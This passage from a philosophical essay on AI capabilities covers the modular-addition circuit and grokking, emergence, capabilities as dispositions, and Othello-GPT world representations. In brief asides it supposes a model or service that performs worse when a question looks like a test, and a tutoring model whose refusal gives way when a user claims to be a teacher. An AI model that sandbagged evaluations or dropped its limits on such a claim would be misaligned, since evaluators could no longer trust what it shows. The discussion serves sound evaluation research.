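### Checking the account

Equations can fit a network's behaviour without describing how the network works. Nanda and colleagues therefore also used ablations, which remove or replace part of a calculation to see what difference it makes. They measured the difference by the loss, the error that training reduces. The intact network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

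Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was, on balance, slightly harming performance.

They also tested the middle steps. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency matched the unit's activity well. When the team replaced the activity of all 433 with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. According to the account, the last weights use the units' activity along only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each clock. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

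So the network depends on the quantities in the equations, and little else in it helps it to add.

### Memorising first, adding later

The network answered all its training questions correctly early on but did badly on questions it had not seen. Its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed and often sudden improvement "grokking".

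Nanda and colleagues looked for the rotation mechanism in earlier versions of the network and found three phases. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the mechanism gradually formed, although the network's ordinary scores hardly changed. They could tell it was forming because removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's answers on the training questions. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and its performance on new questions improved suddenly.

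Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps pushing all weights towards zero, probably caused this last change. The rotation mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, they learned to answer the other questions as soon as they learned the training questions.

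All-or-nothing marking cannot explain this jump, because the loss on new questions, which is a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly. But the mechanism behind the improvement had been forming for thousands of passes. An ability can therefore appear suddenly, even on a continuous measure, and still come from gradual changes in the parts.

### Functional reduction

Kim's account of reduction fits this case closely. To reduce a property functionally, one first defines it by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and its effects. One then finds the lower-level mechanism that fills this role and explains how it does so. In the standard example, biologists first understood a gene as whatever passes on inherited characteristics, and later found that stretches of DNA do this and worked out how.

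For the small network, the role is to take any two numbers below 113 and produce their sum modulo 113. (The next section discusses whether being able to add involves more than giving the right answers.) The mechanism is the set of weights that turns numbers into directions, combines them and compares the result with each possible answer. The trigonometric identities prove that a mechanism of this kind gives the highest score to the right answer, and the ablations show that the network works this way. Kim concluded that when a mechanism fills the role in a particular case, the property has no causal powers in that case beyond those of the mechanism. If he is right, the network's ability to add is a real cause of its answers but gives it no irreducible power.

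The equations account for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers. The remaining 5% also comes from the weights, through the same multiplications and additions, so explaining it doesn't require an extra power. A special power to add is also unlikely to be found in that 5%, because the network did better when the researchers discarded it.

The reduction also doesn't require every network to add in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned quite different mechanisms for the same task. Kim would give each mechanism its own reduction, much as a biologist can explain flight in bees and in birds separately. The discussion of the models that turned hostile covers what this implies for a trait shared by many networks.

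### Is the ability emergent?

For Bedau, a system's behaviour is weakly emergent if there is no shortcut for deriving it from the system's parts. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes him as calling this "a purely formal notion", and he held that even a calculator with unlimited powers would have to simulate such a system. A shortcut nobody has found would therefore still rule out weak emergence. The small network has a shortcut, because anyone who knows its five frequencies can work out its answer from a few cosines without calculating what each of its 512 units does. By this standard, its skill at addition is not even weakly emergent, although it looked mysterious before Nanda and colleagues explained it.

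Nanda and colleagues had no general theory to predict when the improvement would come. If no such theory is possible, and the only way to find out is to run the training, then the way the network acquired the skill is weakly emergent, even though the finished skill is not. The failure to find a theory so far is only modest evidence that none exists.

The philosopher Max Kistler uses a broader notion of emergence, on which a whole can have powers that none of its parts have and still be reducible. None of the 512 units can add alone, since a typical unit only responds to its inputs in a wave-like pattern at one frequency. Hundreds of them in the right arrangement can add, and on Kistler's view, explaining how they do this doesn't make the network's power any less real. Elder-Vass says much the same about organised wholes, except that he calls their powers irreducible. Kistler's wording seems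 better here, since the explanation covers everything the network needs to add.

Krakauer and colleagues draw their standard for emergence from physics. Engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without following any molecules. On their view, emergence requires at least a description like this, which predicts what the system will do and is much shorter than a description of its parts. Abrupt improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient. A program with one missing piece will start to work abruptly when someone adds that piece, but nothing emergent has happened. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find a few quantities inside it that predict its behaviour without reference to the individual weights and activations.

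The rotation account seems to meet this demand. The network has more than 200,000 weights, but five frequencies and their relative strengths predict its answers. Krakauer and colleagues might still hesitate to call the ability emergent, because the network learned only addition and they are reluctant to apply the term when extensive training has in effect programmed a property in. Even if they accepted the ability as emergent, the network would have no new causal power. The short description is useful because it summarises what the parts do, and the researchers extracted it from the weights.

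### Can anyone deduce an ability from neurons?

Havlík argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent because they cannot be deduced from the behaviour of individual neurons. Each neuron follows a simple rule, but the network's response is nonlinear (its output does not change in proportion to its input), and its knowledge is spread over an enormous number of weights. To show how sensitive networks are to their starting point, he cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result of training as much as choosing all of them again at random.

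Havlík says that it is "practically impossible" to predict when a network will acquire an ability. Elsewhere he draws the stronger conclusion that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce from a detailed description of a network's neurons how it generalises.

The small network is a counterexample to the stronger conclusion. It has nonlinear units, it started from random weights, and its skill is spread over hundreds of units. It also grokked, which is one of Havlík's examples of emergent behaviour. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless worked out from its weights how it adds and why it gets new questions right. Havlík could restrict the claim to large models, but he would then need a reason to think size makes deduction impossible and not just longer.

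Sensitivity to the starting weights does not provide that reason. It makes it hard to predict which network training will produce, but it does not show that the resulting network's behaviour cannot be deduced. Havlík himself accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input.

The argument also depends on whether a description of the neurons includes the connections between them. Nobody can deduce what the network will do from a description that leaves them out, but if it includes the connections and their weights, each answer follows by arithmetic, as in the Feynman runs.

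Havlík's argument is stronger when it concerns how researchers find explanations. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network could add before they looked inside, and someone with only a list of its weights might never have thought of clocks. Research on multiplication shows how much the choice of concepts matters. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier findings suggested that networks multiply modulo a prime number by a less intelligible method than they use for addition. Researchers had been looking for waves that suit addition. The new analysis used a version of the same mathematical tool that suits multiplication, and found a simple pattern in which the network turns multiplication into addition.

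The method resembles the use of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. The network's skill seemed to resist explanation until researchers tried the right tool, and explaining it required no change to the network. Havlík's argument therefore shows that deducing abilities is often difficult in practice and may depend on having the right concepts, but not that a network has any causal power its parts don't supply.

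### How far full explanations reach

Complete explanations like this one still mostly cover small networks with a single task. Nanda and colleagues say that theirs took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. Later studies have extended the idea to other small cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), for example, describes an image-generating network that learned to use the same trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures.

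Large language models are much harder to explain this way. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that a faithful description of their model's mechanisms apparently needs "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for relatively simple tasks. No account of three-digit addition in the largest GPT-3 model seems to come close to the one for the small network. The role is clear enough, but nobody has identified the whole mechanism or shown that it fills the role.

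The case against an irreducible power in GPT-3 therefore has to rest on the general argument that a model's weights and input fix its output through ordinary arithmetic, rather than on a finished functional reduction. That argument applies to models of any size. Even an overwhelmingly large causal graph would still describe how the parts affect one another.

If no shorter description of GPT-3's addition exists, Bedau would count the skill as weakly emergent, because only a simulation could derive it from the parts. Krakauer and colleagues would deny that it is emergent, because no compact description could replace the parts. They could still agree about everything that causes the model's answers.

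## Measuring arithmetic skill: capabilities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability is a disposition, so a single test score does not measure it. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, scored 80% on three-digit sums. Most people would take that score as a measure of how well the model can add, but on this view it cannot show what the model would do under the many conditions in which nobody will ever test it.

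### A capability as a curve

An engineer who wants to know how fragile a glass is finds out how the chance of breakage changes with the force of a blow. Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to measure models in the same way. They write the quantity to measure as

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct answer to a sum. π stands for the features of the situation that affect v, such as the length of the numbers, and θ stands for the relevant properties of the model. The expression is the probability of v given π and θ. To measure it, one keeps the model fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs.

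Task demands are features of a situation that make a behaviour harder or easier, as extra digits do for addition. Incentives are features that make the model more or less inclined to behave that way, such as a user giving a moral reason for a request. A capability is a disposition whose probability of manifesting varies with task demands, and a propensity is one whose probability varies with incentives. A model can be very capable of something but have little propensity to do it.

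Voudouris and colleagues set three requirements for any disposition:

- **Causal basis:** the system must have properties that, together with the situation, cause the behaviour. For a glass this is its material, and for a model its weights and architecture.
- **Gradedness:** dispositions come in degrees.
- **Comparability:** it must make sense to say that one system has more of the disposition than another, even if nobody has tested the two in identical conditions.

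The first requirement distinguishes a disposition from a mere pattern in test results. Researchers need evidence that a basis exists but don't need to know how it works, so they could measure a model's skill at addition without the kind of analysis that Nanda and colleagues did on their small network.

Arithmetic is one of the paper's two illustrations, neither of which includes data. The relevant features might be the number of steps in a problem, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carries. A researcher can measure all of these before testing the model. By contrast, item response theory, a common statistical method, usually estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models from the same table of right and wrong answers. A question then counts as hard because many models failed it, and adding a new model to the table can change the scores of all the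 others.

The second illustration is honesty under pressure. The behaviour v is giving advice the model is not supposed to give, and the features are how well the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. "Honesty" is an odd name for this, since a model can give forbidden advice honestly. Such mismatches are common in AI testing. Voudouris and colleagues themselves cite a review of 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, in which nearly half were meant to measure something with a disputed definition or no definition at all.

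Capabilities and propensities may also need curves of different shapes. More capability never makes success less likely, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. They therefore model success as highest when the propensity lies within an "ideal band". In their tests on six families of language models, propensities estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, which is some evidence that the estimates reflect something stable in the models.

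### What an average hides

Suppose a model gets 62.5% on 12,500 competition math problems. Voudouris and colleagues compare this score to a temperature reading taken without a thermometer. Someone dips eight makeshift indicators into a cup of tea, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the person reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would usually score higher, but the score also depends on which indicators were available.

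An invented example shows what such an average can hide. Two imaginary models, A and B, add pairs of numbers with one to seven digits, and the test has equally many questions of each length. Their success falls along the S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here d is the number of digits, θ is the number of digits at which the model gets half the sums right, and a determines how steeply the success rate falls around that point. In the original formula, a describes the question, not the model. Both models have θ = 4, but a is 3 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

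| Digits (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% |
| 2 | 100% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 38% |
| 6 | 0% | 27% |
| 7 | 0% | 18% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** |

Someone who needs to add three-digit prices should choose A, although the averages are the same. The average also depends on the mix of questions. On a test with only one to three digits, A would get 98% and B 72%, and with only five to seven digits, A would get 2% and B 28%. A single number makes ranking easy, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowing when and why models fail is often much more important.

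Because the two curves cross, neither model is simply better at addition, which limits the sense in which their skills are comparable. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer usefully distinguish a disposition's strength from its robustness. Its strength is how likely it is to show itself in the right conditions, and its robustness is how wide the range of those conditions is. A dog that always sits for its owner but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a robust one. Model A's skill is stronger on short sums, and Model B's is more robust across lengths.

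A curve can also mislead if it tracks the wrong feature. Imagine a model C that adds each column of digits correctly but never carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 55 add up to nine or less, so with random digits C gets 55% of one-digit sums right, 30% of two-digit sums and 17% of three-digit sums. Its accuracy falls with length only because longer sums are more likely to need a carry. C gets 4231 + 5326 right but 7 + 5 wrong. To find this out, a researcher has to keep the length fixed and vary the carries, which is why Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to state and test hypotheses about causes.

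At temperature zero, with the order of additions fixed, a model gets any particular sum right every time or never, so a score of 50% on four-digit sums means that it gets half of those sums right. Voudouris and colleagues use probabilities because they take the causal relations to be typically probabilistic, but here each probability would be 0 or 1 if π specified every digit of both numbers. The skill comes in degrees because we group different sums together, and the model need not have any power that works half the time.

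### Succeeding when it tries

A model can give a correct answer by coincidence, and it can fail to give one because it was doing something else. To address both problems, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the question, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries to. Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in a similar way. Carro and colleagues adopt Harding and Sharadin's way of identifying the model under test.

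A model's output counts as an attempt at X if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X. Trying in this sense requires no will or consciousness. One test is whether the output changes when a relevant part of the question changes, and stays the same when only an irrelevant part does. For example, a model that answers 57 to "23 + 34" should answer 58 to "24 + 34" and still answer 57 to "23 plus 34". If a user tells the model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct, but the model would also answer 57 to "24 + 34", so it wasn't trying to add.

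The check lets us tell whether a model is trying to add without first knowing whether it can, which keeps the analysis from being circular. Which changes are relevant depends on arithmetic, not on the model, and a wrong answer can still pass the check. But an evaluator could make almost any model seem able by dismissing its wrong answers as cases where it didn't try. To prevent this, Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to decide in advance what counts as trying.

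Model C shows that the problem doesn't go away entirely. Asked for 27 + 35, it answers 52. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so by the practical check it is trying to add and failing. But the best explanation of its answers is that it adds without carrying, and it succeeds at that every time. On this description it never tries to add, so it never fails when it tries. Harding and Sharadin could still deny that C can add, since they advise caution about abilities that a model rarely tries to use. A clearer rule would be that a model must reliably try and succeed under the same conditions. Behaviour alone may not settle what a model is trying to do, however, and they accept that researchers may have to look inside it. (Whether goals themselves are dispositions is a question for the agent in a grid world, discussed later.)

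### Masked and vanishing dispositions

A tutoring model trained to give pupils hints but never answers would score zero on sums of every length, so its curve would be flat. But if it gives correct answers to anyone who claims to be a teacher checking the exercise, it can add. Its refusals mask the capability, meaning that they keep it from showing but don't remove it. To reveal it, an evaluator would have to vary the incentives as well as the task demands.

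Masks are a standard problem for analyses of dispositions. Van Rooij and Schulz (2019), in *Natural kinds and dispositions*, use Alexander Bird's example of an antidote. A poison is still poisonous when someone who has taken the antidote drinks it and survives. David Lewis's condition that the object keep the intrinsic property behind its disposition doesn't help, because the poison keeps that property and the drinker still lives.

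Lewis designed his condition for cases in which the test changes the object, like the dead wire that becomes live when touched. C. B. Martin's "electro-fink" does the opposite and makes a live wire go dead the instant someone touches it, so the disposition vanishes when tested. Lewis can explain this, because the wire would have given a shock if it had stayed live. Kistler points out in *The Material Mind* that household circuit breakers work on the same principle.

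A trained model's weights don't change while it runs, so a model by itself can't lose a capability at the moment of testing as Martin's wire does. A service built around a model can lose one if its program passes every request that looks like a test to a weaker model. If the model itself gives worse answers because a question looks like a test, its capability is masked, since the weights that could produce better answers are still there.

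An antidote is separate from the poison, while training a model to refuse changes the model itself, so a filter that deletes answers after the model has written them is a closer match for the antidote. Bird raised a similar issue about a nuclear reactor with safety rods. He held that the reactor as a whole has no disposition to explode. Kistler replies that the uranium without the rods does have one, but that is a claim about a different object. Voudouris and colleagues make the same point about a fragile glass in a protective box, and ask evaluators to state whether they are testing the model alone or the whole product.

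Refusal training can still count as a mask if the mechanism for adding survives it. If certain prompts or a little further training brought the correct answers back, that would suggest the mechanism had survived. Training could also destroy the mechanism, much as annealing, a heat treatment, removes a metal alloy's brittleness. Two tutoring models could therefore both score zero, one because it refuses to answer and the other because it can no longer add.

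The hardest case is a tutor that no prompt can get to answer. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it never tries. Harding and Sharadin recognise that this is a problem for their analysis, and suggest requiring that the model have some practically available action that leads to success. It may be simpler to distinguish working out a sum from stating the answer. The tutor may still work out the sum internally even though no prompt can get it to state the result. Researchers could check whether it does from its activations.

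Saying that a model would add correctly unless something prevented it tells us almost nothing, but masks make it tempting to defend any capability claim this way. Kistler's sensible rule is that we should accept a power that does not show itself only if we have independent evidence of what is interfering with it. The tutor meets this standard because we know about its training and some users do get answers. Model C would meet it only if someone found something that stops it from carrying.

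### Does the disposition do the causing?

When a model gets a sum right, people may say that it did so because it can add. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that dispositions never cause anything. Voudouris and colleagues cite this very paper for their three requirements. As Kistler presents it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every disposition has a causal basis, which together with the trigger is enough to cause the behaviour.
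2. The disposition is not identical with its basis, because things with different bases can share the same disposition, and a thing could have had the same disposition with a different basis.
3. Effects do not generally have two separate causes that are each enough to produce them.
4. So the disposition itself causes nothing.

The networks that learned different mechanisms for modular addition illustrate the second step. If the argument is right, "it got the sum right because it can add" means that something in the weights produced the answer, but the ability to add was not itself a cause.

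David Armstrong rejected the second step. He held that a glass's fragility is its microscopic structure, described by what it does, so the disposition causes whatever the structure causes and adds no power of its own. On this view, two networks with different mechanisms have different properties that share the name "can add".

Kistler objects that both sides assume that only properties of the parts can be causes. He argues first that "dispositional" describes a way of referring to a property, not a kind of property. The property we call fragility can also have a scientific description, so calling it a disposition gives no reason to think it causes nothing. He then argues that the property behind a disposition can belong to the whole. The parts determine this property and bring about the behaviour only through it. On his view, a person's decision to write a word can therefore cause the writing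 without being identical with any microscopic property of the brain.

The first of these points is convincing, and it helps answer Molière's joke about doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue". This explanation is nearly empty as a general statement, but it can be informative about a particular case. A glass that falls on a mine will break even if it isn't fragile, so learning that a glass broke because it was fragile rules out causes like the mine. Similarly, if we learn that a model got a sum right because it can add, we can rule out that it copied the answer from the prompt.

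Kistler's case for the causal role of the whole is weaker. He observes that a particle without parts cannot have a causal basis in its parts, so some causal bases are not microscopic. That is true, but the same conclusion doesn't follow for things that have parts. He also describes research by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's judgments of which colours look alike, including red and violet, fit a circle. Shepard inferred this structure without knowing which neurons were involved. His result shows that we can have good evidence for a property of a whole person before we know its basis, but not that the property causes anything the neurons don't.

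Kistler's indirect route is also hard to find in a network. Each number in the computation comes directly from earlier numbers, and no step takes the model's overall skill as an input. Kistler could reply that the skill just is the organisation of the weights as a whole. The skill's power would then come entirely from the parts as arranged, and his view requires no more than that.

### Powers that need no basis

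Some realists about powers argue that there are fundamental dispositions with no further basis. An electron is disposed to repel other electrons, but as far as physicists know it has no internal structure that could explain this. George Molnar considered and rejected three ways to avoid the conclusion that its disposition has no basis: the basis might be the universe as a whole, there might be endless smaller levels of structure, or the electron's basic properties might not be dispositions. Stephen Mumford likewise concluded that we can describe such a basic property only by what it disposes its bearer to do.

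Humeans are suspicious of powers that guarantee their effects. Kistler quotes J. L. Mackie's objection that such powers would create logical connections between separate things, and Humeans deny that such connections exist.

Kistler replies that powers explain why certain dispositions always occur together. A charged particle is disposed to move in an electric field, to attract opposite charges, and to change course when it moves through a magnetic field. If charge were only a list of conditionals, the fact that these dispositions always occur together would be unexplained, but a single underlying property explains it. A Humean can accept this property, however, and say that laws, which are just regularities, connect it to its effects.

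The same reasoning is useful for models, whichever side is right about electrons. A model may be able to add numbers written in digits, in words or in a table. If it gains and loses these skills together, one mechanism probably produces them all. If it can gain or lose one without the others, "it can add" covers several capabilities. But any such mechanism would be in the weights. Molnar's argument doesn't apply to a language model, which has billions of parts, because the argument concerns things without parts.

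Bird, another realist, holds that each fundamental disposition manifests in only one way, and that any disposition with several kinds of manifestation reduces to something more basic. By that standard, a skill as varied as addition cannot be fundamental. Kistler disputes Bird's principle, but his own example of a fundamental power with many manifestations is electric charge, a property of particles. Humeans and realists may therefore disagree about the charge of the electrons in a chip and still give the same account of how the model adds.

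### What a capability claim requires

Suppose three systems have each answered a hundred sums correctly. One prints random digits and has been lucky, another sends every sum to a calculator, and the third has weights that carry out addition. The lucky system cannot add, so there is no reason to expect its next answer to be right. The system with the calculator can add, but the model inside it can only use a calculator. The third model can add by itself, because its own properties, together with the question, cause the correct answers. A claim that a model has a capability needs this kind of causal basis in the model. Without one, the claim would only record past successes or describe another part of the system. A Humean can accept this, as Lewis did for dispositions in general.

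The basis also matters for prediction. Voudouris and colleagues hope to estimate dangerous capabilities from safe tasks, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This works only if the same causes affect performance on both kinds of task, and they accept that finding features common to both is the main scientific challenge. In arithmetic, for example, a model that has memorised short sums might have the same curve as a model with a general method up to three digits, but a very different one beyond that.

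Training explains how a model acquired a skill, but having the skill doesn't depend on that history. Kasirzadeh and McGeer stress that people and animals acquire their abilities by practice and lose them without it. They accept, though, that an exact physical copy of a skilled creature would have the same abilities. A model is much easier to copy. Someone can transfer its weights to another computer, and the copy will add as well as the original without any training of its own.

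When researchers calculate the θ in the formula from test results, its value only summarises what the model does. It doesn't name a further power of the whole model, although Voudouris and colleagues say that θ and the situation together determine the outcome. Models A and B both have θ = 4 but behave very differently, so the rest of the explanation has to come from their weights.

Suppose two models have the same weights and architecture, but one also has an irreducible power to add. If the power changed any answers, that model would depart from the arithmetic, and there was no sign of this in the Feynman runs. If the power never changed an answer, the two models would have the same curve and respond in the same way to every change in the question. We would then have equal reason to say that each can add, so the statement that a model can add cannot depend on the extra power.

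Kasirzadeh and McGeer favour a more modest kind of irreducibility. They think theories of large-scale behaviour may need large-scale dispositions, even though more basic features underlie those dispositions. Someone deciding whether to trust model A with five-digit sums would learn more from its curve than from a list of its weights, but that makes the capability irreducible only in explanation, not in its causes.

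## The board inside an Othello-playing model: high-level causes tested by intervention

Someone can know that a model has a capability without knowing what inside the model produces the correct answers. But many statements about models name an inner cause. People say, for example, that a game-playing model chose a square because it took a nearby disc to be white. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested a claim of this kind in *Emergent World Representations* by changing the supposed cause inside a model and checking whether its moves changed to match.

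### A model trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

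Li and colleagues trained a transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, on such lists. Each of the 60 squares that start empty was one token, and the model's only task was to predict the next token. They didn't give it the rules, a picture of the board or even the information that B4 is next to C4. The model has eight layers and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), about 25 million weights.

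One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version learned from far fewer games, all from championships, and made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check that the model had not just memorised games, the team retrained it on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

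### Reading the board from the activations

The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the model's activations. A probe is a small program trained to predict some feature from those activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

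Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, only slightly better than the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, a nonlinear probe may be computing the board from the moves instead of reading it from the model's activations. The high error rate on the untrained network is some evidence against this, because that network's activations also carry some information about the moves.

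Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc that stays where it is therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. The earlier linear probes had tested whether discs were black or white, which the model doesn't encode in a simple way. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for those for black, white and empty. The model's encoding suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in these terms.

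A high score can be misleading if most squares can be predicted from the moves alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a baseline that records which player placed each disc but never changes a disc's colour. It got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model keeps track of captures. When squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the baseline got 81% and the linear probe 99%. The activations therefore contain the effects of captures in a form that a linear probe can read.

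### Editing the board

The model might still not use this information. To find out, Li and colleagues took a partly finished game, chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black on E6. They did not change the list of moves given to the model. If the model uses its inner board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

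They scored the result by counting illegal moves among the model's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the edit. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same altered boards. The team then tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the model averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without. The second test is more impressive because the model could not have learned in training which moves follow from these boards.

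Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a simpler edit. They took the list of numbers that stands for "this square is mine" in their linear probe and added a multiple of it to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. They also erased discs from the inner board, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

Both teams edited several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at only one layer, the next layer partly changed it back, because later layers also use earlier information about the board that the edit didn't change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the board to notes on scratch paper that several layers write and read.

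The board doesn't explain every move, however. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which they could read off the complete board with the earliest at which they could read off the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, more often towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But edits to the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably uses the board alongside other methods.

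### Replications and disputes

Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to several language models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites work that found a linear encoding of the board even in a single-layer transformer.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on pairs of games with different rules. One model learned ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. In that model, an edit based on probes for one game worked nearly as well in the other. They also trained a model on two copies of Othello that used different tokens for the same squares. The model's two encodings of the board had a similarity of only about 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. Rotating one encoding to fit the other as closely as possible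 raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random encodings treated the same way.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are more sceptical. They tested how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. In the simplest version of the test, they randomly assign 0 or 1 to every possible state, such as an Othello board, train the model on a few labelled examples, and have it label new ones. They repeat this with many random labellings. A model that generalises by the board should always give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The Othello models did this only weakly. They generalised more by which moves were legal next, so they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

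This is consistent with the editing experiments, which show that the trained model uses the board to find legal moves. Vafa and colleagues show that it doesn't readily use the board for new tasks, perhaps because its original task needs the board only for finding those moves. So even if the model "knows the board", we shouldn't expect it to learn quickly to count the white discs.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and so have a kind of understanding of the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the evidence supports this only if "understanding" means using an acquired representation in the domain where researchers tested it. A system may reason well with a representation it already has and still lack a particular way of making another.

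### Causes as things that make a difference

The claim that the inner board causes the model's moves fits interventionism, the account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward published in 2003. On this account, X causes Y if, under some conditions, changing X by an intervention would change Y. An intervention must override whatever normally determines X and must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.

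A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather, because air pressure affects both. Even if a probe reads the board in Othello-GPT accurately, the board could likewise predict the model's moves without causing them. But editing the board does change the moves the model predicts. Woodward's definition also explains why editing several layers was reasonable. If the model can restore the old disc at the next layer, the edit has not fully overridden what normally determines the board.

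Nothing in this definition requires X to be small or physically basic. An economist can say that a rise in interest rates reduced borrowing without describing what happened in anyone's brain. Interventionism also doesn't specify what makes Y depend on X. A Humean can treat the dependence as part of a regular pattern, and a realist can trace it to powers of the chip or the activations. "The model chose that square because it had E6 as white" can therefore be a true causal statement even if the weights and activations supply all the power involved. (Some philosophers argue that the activations then leave the board with no causal work to do, an argument that comes up with the CoinRun agent below.)

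### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Researchers often want to test a whole algorithm and not just one variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general theory of how to do this. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for calculating each variable from others. The network has a great many variables and the algorithm only a few. A mapping specifies which states of the network correspond to which values in the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding results:

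translation of (result of the edited network) = result of the edited algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it does so in two steps, as (a + b) + c. The proposed inner variable is S = a + b. To test this, we need a base input and a source input:

1. We run the network on the base, (1, 2, 3). Here S should be 3, and the output is 6.
2. We run it on the source, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations that are supposed to encode S, which should now be 9.
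3. We run it on the base again, but replace the activations for S with the recorded ones.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3, so its output changes from 6 to 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention because it gives an inner variable the value it would have had with a different input.

One swap is not enough to show that a network computes a + b first. With these numbers, a network that computes a + (b + c) would also give 12 if we replaced its value for b + c, since 1 + 11 = 12. Each number in the source is 3 more than the matching number in the base, so replacing the sum of any two adds 6 to the output. The table shows three more tests on two invented networks. In each test, we replace the value of one inner unit that we suspect holds a + b.

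| Base | Source | Prediction if the unit holds a + b | Network 1 (unit holds a + b) | Network 2 (unit holds b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
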